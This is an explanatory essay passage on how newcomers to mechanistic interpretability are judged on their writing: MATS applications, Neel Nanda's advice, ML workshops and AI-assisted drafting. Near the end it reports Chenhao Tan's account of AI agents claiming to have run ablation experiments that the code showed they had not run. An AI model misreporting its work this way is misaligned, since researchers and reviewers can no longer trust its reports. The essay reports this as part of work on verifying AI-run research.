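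The rest of MATS puts less weight on a single piece of writing. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS asked for two answers of about 200 to 600 words and a 20-minute reasoning test. Empirical research applicants who passed the first stage then took one or two tests of research taste and technical skill. Many mentors add their own interviews and tasks. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a successful applicant with no machine learning experience recommends applying to fewer streams and writing better answers. The applicant also describes doing poorly on several parts, however, and warns that luck plays a role.

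Writing matters less directly to employers. Nanda, who hires for his team at Google DeepMind, says that hiring managers want hard-to-fake evidence, and that public research is the best kind. The skills he lists include engineering, designing experiments and criticizing one's own work, but not writing. An applicant needs to write well enough for an employer to recognize those skills in a paper. Clear papers can't make up for weak engineering, one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers.

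Workshops, small meetings attached to large conferences, are a common place for a first paper. For the first edition of the field's main workshop, held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the organizers invited "distillations" among other work (*Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*). Distillations are the kind of explanatory work Olah and Carter wanted to encourage. For the edition at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, the organizers invited papers that "convincingly argue for why they further the field" (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). For the next edition, at ICML, they welcomed work at any stage (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

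| Selector | Required | Welcomed |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's MATS stream, August 2025 | A write-up and executive summary of original research | Use of AI tools; applicants without experience |
| MATS, cohort starting January 2027 | Two longer answers and a reasoning test, then further tests or stream applications | People who have applied before |
| Workshop at ICML 2024 | At most four or eight pages | Distillations, negative results, software, datasets |
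| Workshop at NeurIPS 2025 | New research, in at most four or nine pages | Any topic that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it |

BlackboxNLP, the longer-running workshop for language researchers, added a special track in 2026 on whether interpretability results are reproducible and reliable, according to its call for papers. The track gives newcomers a place to publish careful checks of other people's findings. Nanda considers such checks valuable but warns that many reviewers don't count them as new.

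### Newcomers and large illustrated articles

A MATS applicant has at most 22 hours for both research and writing. A Distill article often took more than 100 hours, and Ameisen's team had help from data visualization specialists. Distill's reviewers also scored the style and impact of diagrams. Nanda's criteria for applicants don't mention design, so a newcomer who uses a clear bar chart is at no obvious disadvantage.

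The two kinds of writing also suit different findings. The long attribution graph paper covers ten behaviors of one model, and many readers value it as a collection to explore. Reducing it to three claims would remove most of what they value. Nanda's format works better for a question with a definite answer, such as whether a probe beats word counting. His research has moved toward practical problems such as detecting deception, where a comparison with simpler methods often matters more than a new kind of diagram.

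Nanda accepts that his format leaves out useful things, such as what went wrong along the way and intuitions the author can't fully defend. He recommends putting these in an appendix or a separate blog post. He also suggests publishing a notebook that runs the main parts of the code. A notebook takes far less design work than a polished interactive figure, and readers can do more with it.

### What AI systems make cheaper

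By 2026, people had turned Nanda's advice into instructions for AI systems. max-andr's *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide* (2026) combines it with advice from three other researchers in a file that Claude can follow when drafting or polishing a paper. skills.sh's *AI Paper Writing* has an AI system turn a draft or a list of results into one to three claims and state the scope of each.

Nanda uses AI in his own writing too. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he thanks "my co-author Gemini 2.5 Pro", which he had given a long voice memo and many of his earlier posts. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said he had largely left the slides to an AI image tool, after publishing the posts they were based on at four o'clock the previous morning. But he advises authors not to paste an AI draft into a paper. He suggests asking for one to get past writer's block,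 partly because irritation with a bad draft can get a writer started.

AI tools have greatly reduced the work of drafting and reformatting, and much of the programming behind a slider or a clickable chart. This should help newcomers most, because they have no design staff. The tools remove much of the labor that wore out Distill's editors, but someone still has to decide what a figure should show and check that it does. The bug in the 2021 paper on transformers produced a diagram that was tidier than the correct one, and an author who has not read the code behind an AI-built figure is less likely to catch an error like that.

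An author who lets an AI system produce all the writing and figures may get a clear article but miss what they would have learned by doing the work. Nanda says he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up, and Gabriel Goh found gaps in his own understanding of momentum while building interactive figures.

### Checking that authors understand their own work

An application with three tidy claims and a stated limitation used to be some evidence that its author could think clearly about research. It is weaker evidence now that an AI system can write in that format on request, and the people who select applicants have responded in different ways.

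Nanda strongly encourages applicants to his stream to use AI, because he wants to know how well they will work with the tools they would normally use. But he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI text. This standard is easier to enforce than a ban on AI, since he only has to judge the quality of the text, not who wrote it.

ICML's 2026 rules let authors use AI but hold them responsible for everything in the paper, and submitting low-quality AI text can count as misconduct. The organizers also worried about people submitting many small variations on one idea, a problem AI has made worse, so they told reviewers to treat an author's other submissions to the conference as prior work. Each paper therefore has to add something to the rest. These rules discourage careless submissions but don't test whether an author can explain the paper.

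Selectors also use AI. A language model did the first screening for MATS's summer 2026 program, which had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* Applicants therefore had to make their strengths clear to a model before a mentor read their writing.

Checking the research itself is harder to automate. In a talk called *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan presented a system that checks whether AI-run research followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when run again, and whether the findings extend to new cases. Among other problems, he described AI agents claiming to have removed parts of a method and tested the effect when the code showed they hadn't. Someone who read only the write-up couldn't have noticed this. Tan also pointed out that nobody yet has good tools for evaluating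 the AI evaluators.

Interviews and supervised projects are still useful for this reason. A mentor could ask the student with the medical probe why they chose layer 12, or what results they would expect on a third forum. Someone who ran the experiment should be able to answer, even if an AI system wrote the summary. But a mentor can interview only a few people, so most applicants will still depend on their writing to get an interview.
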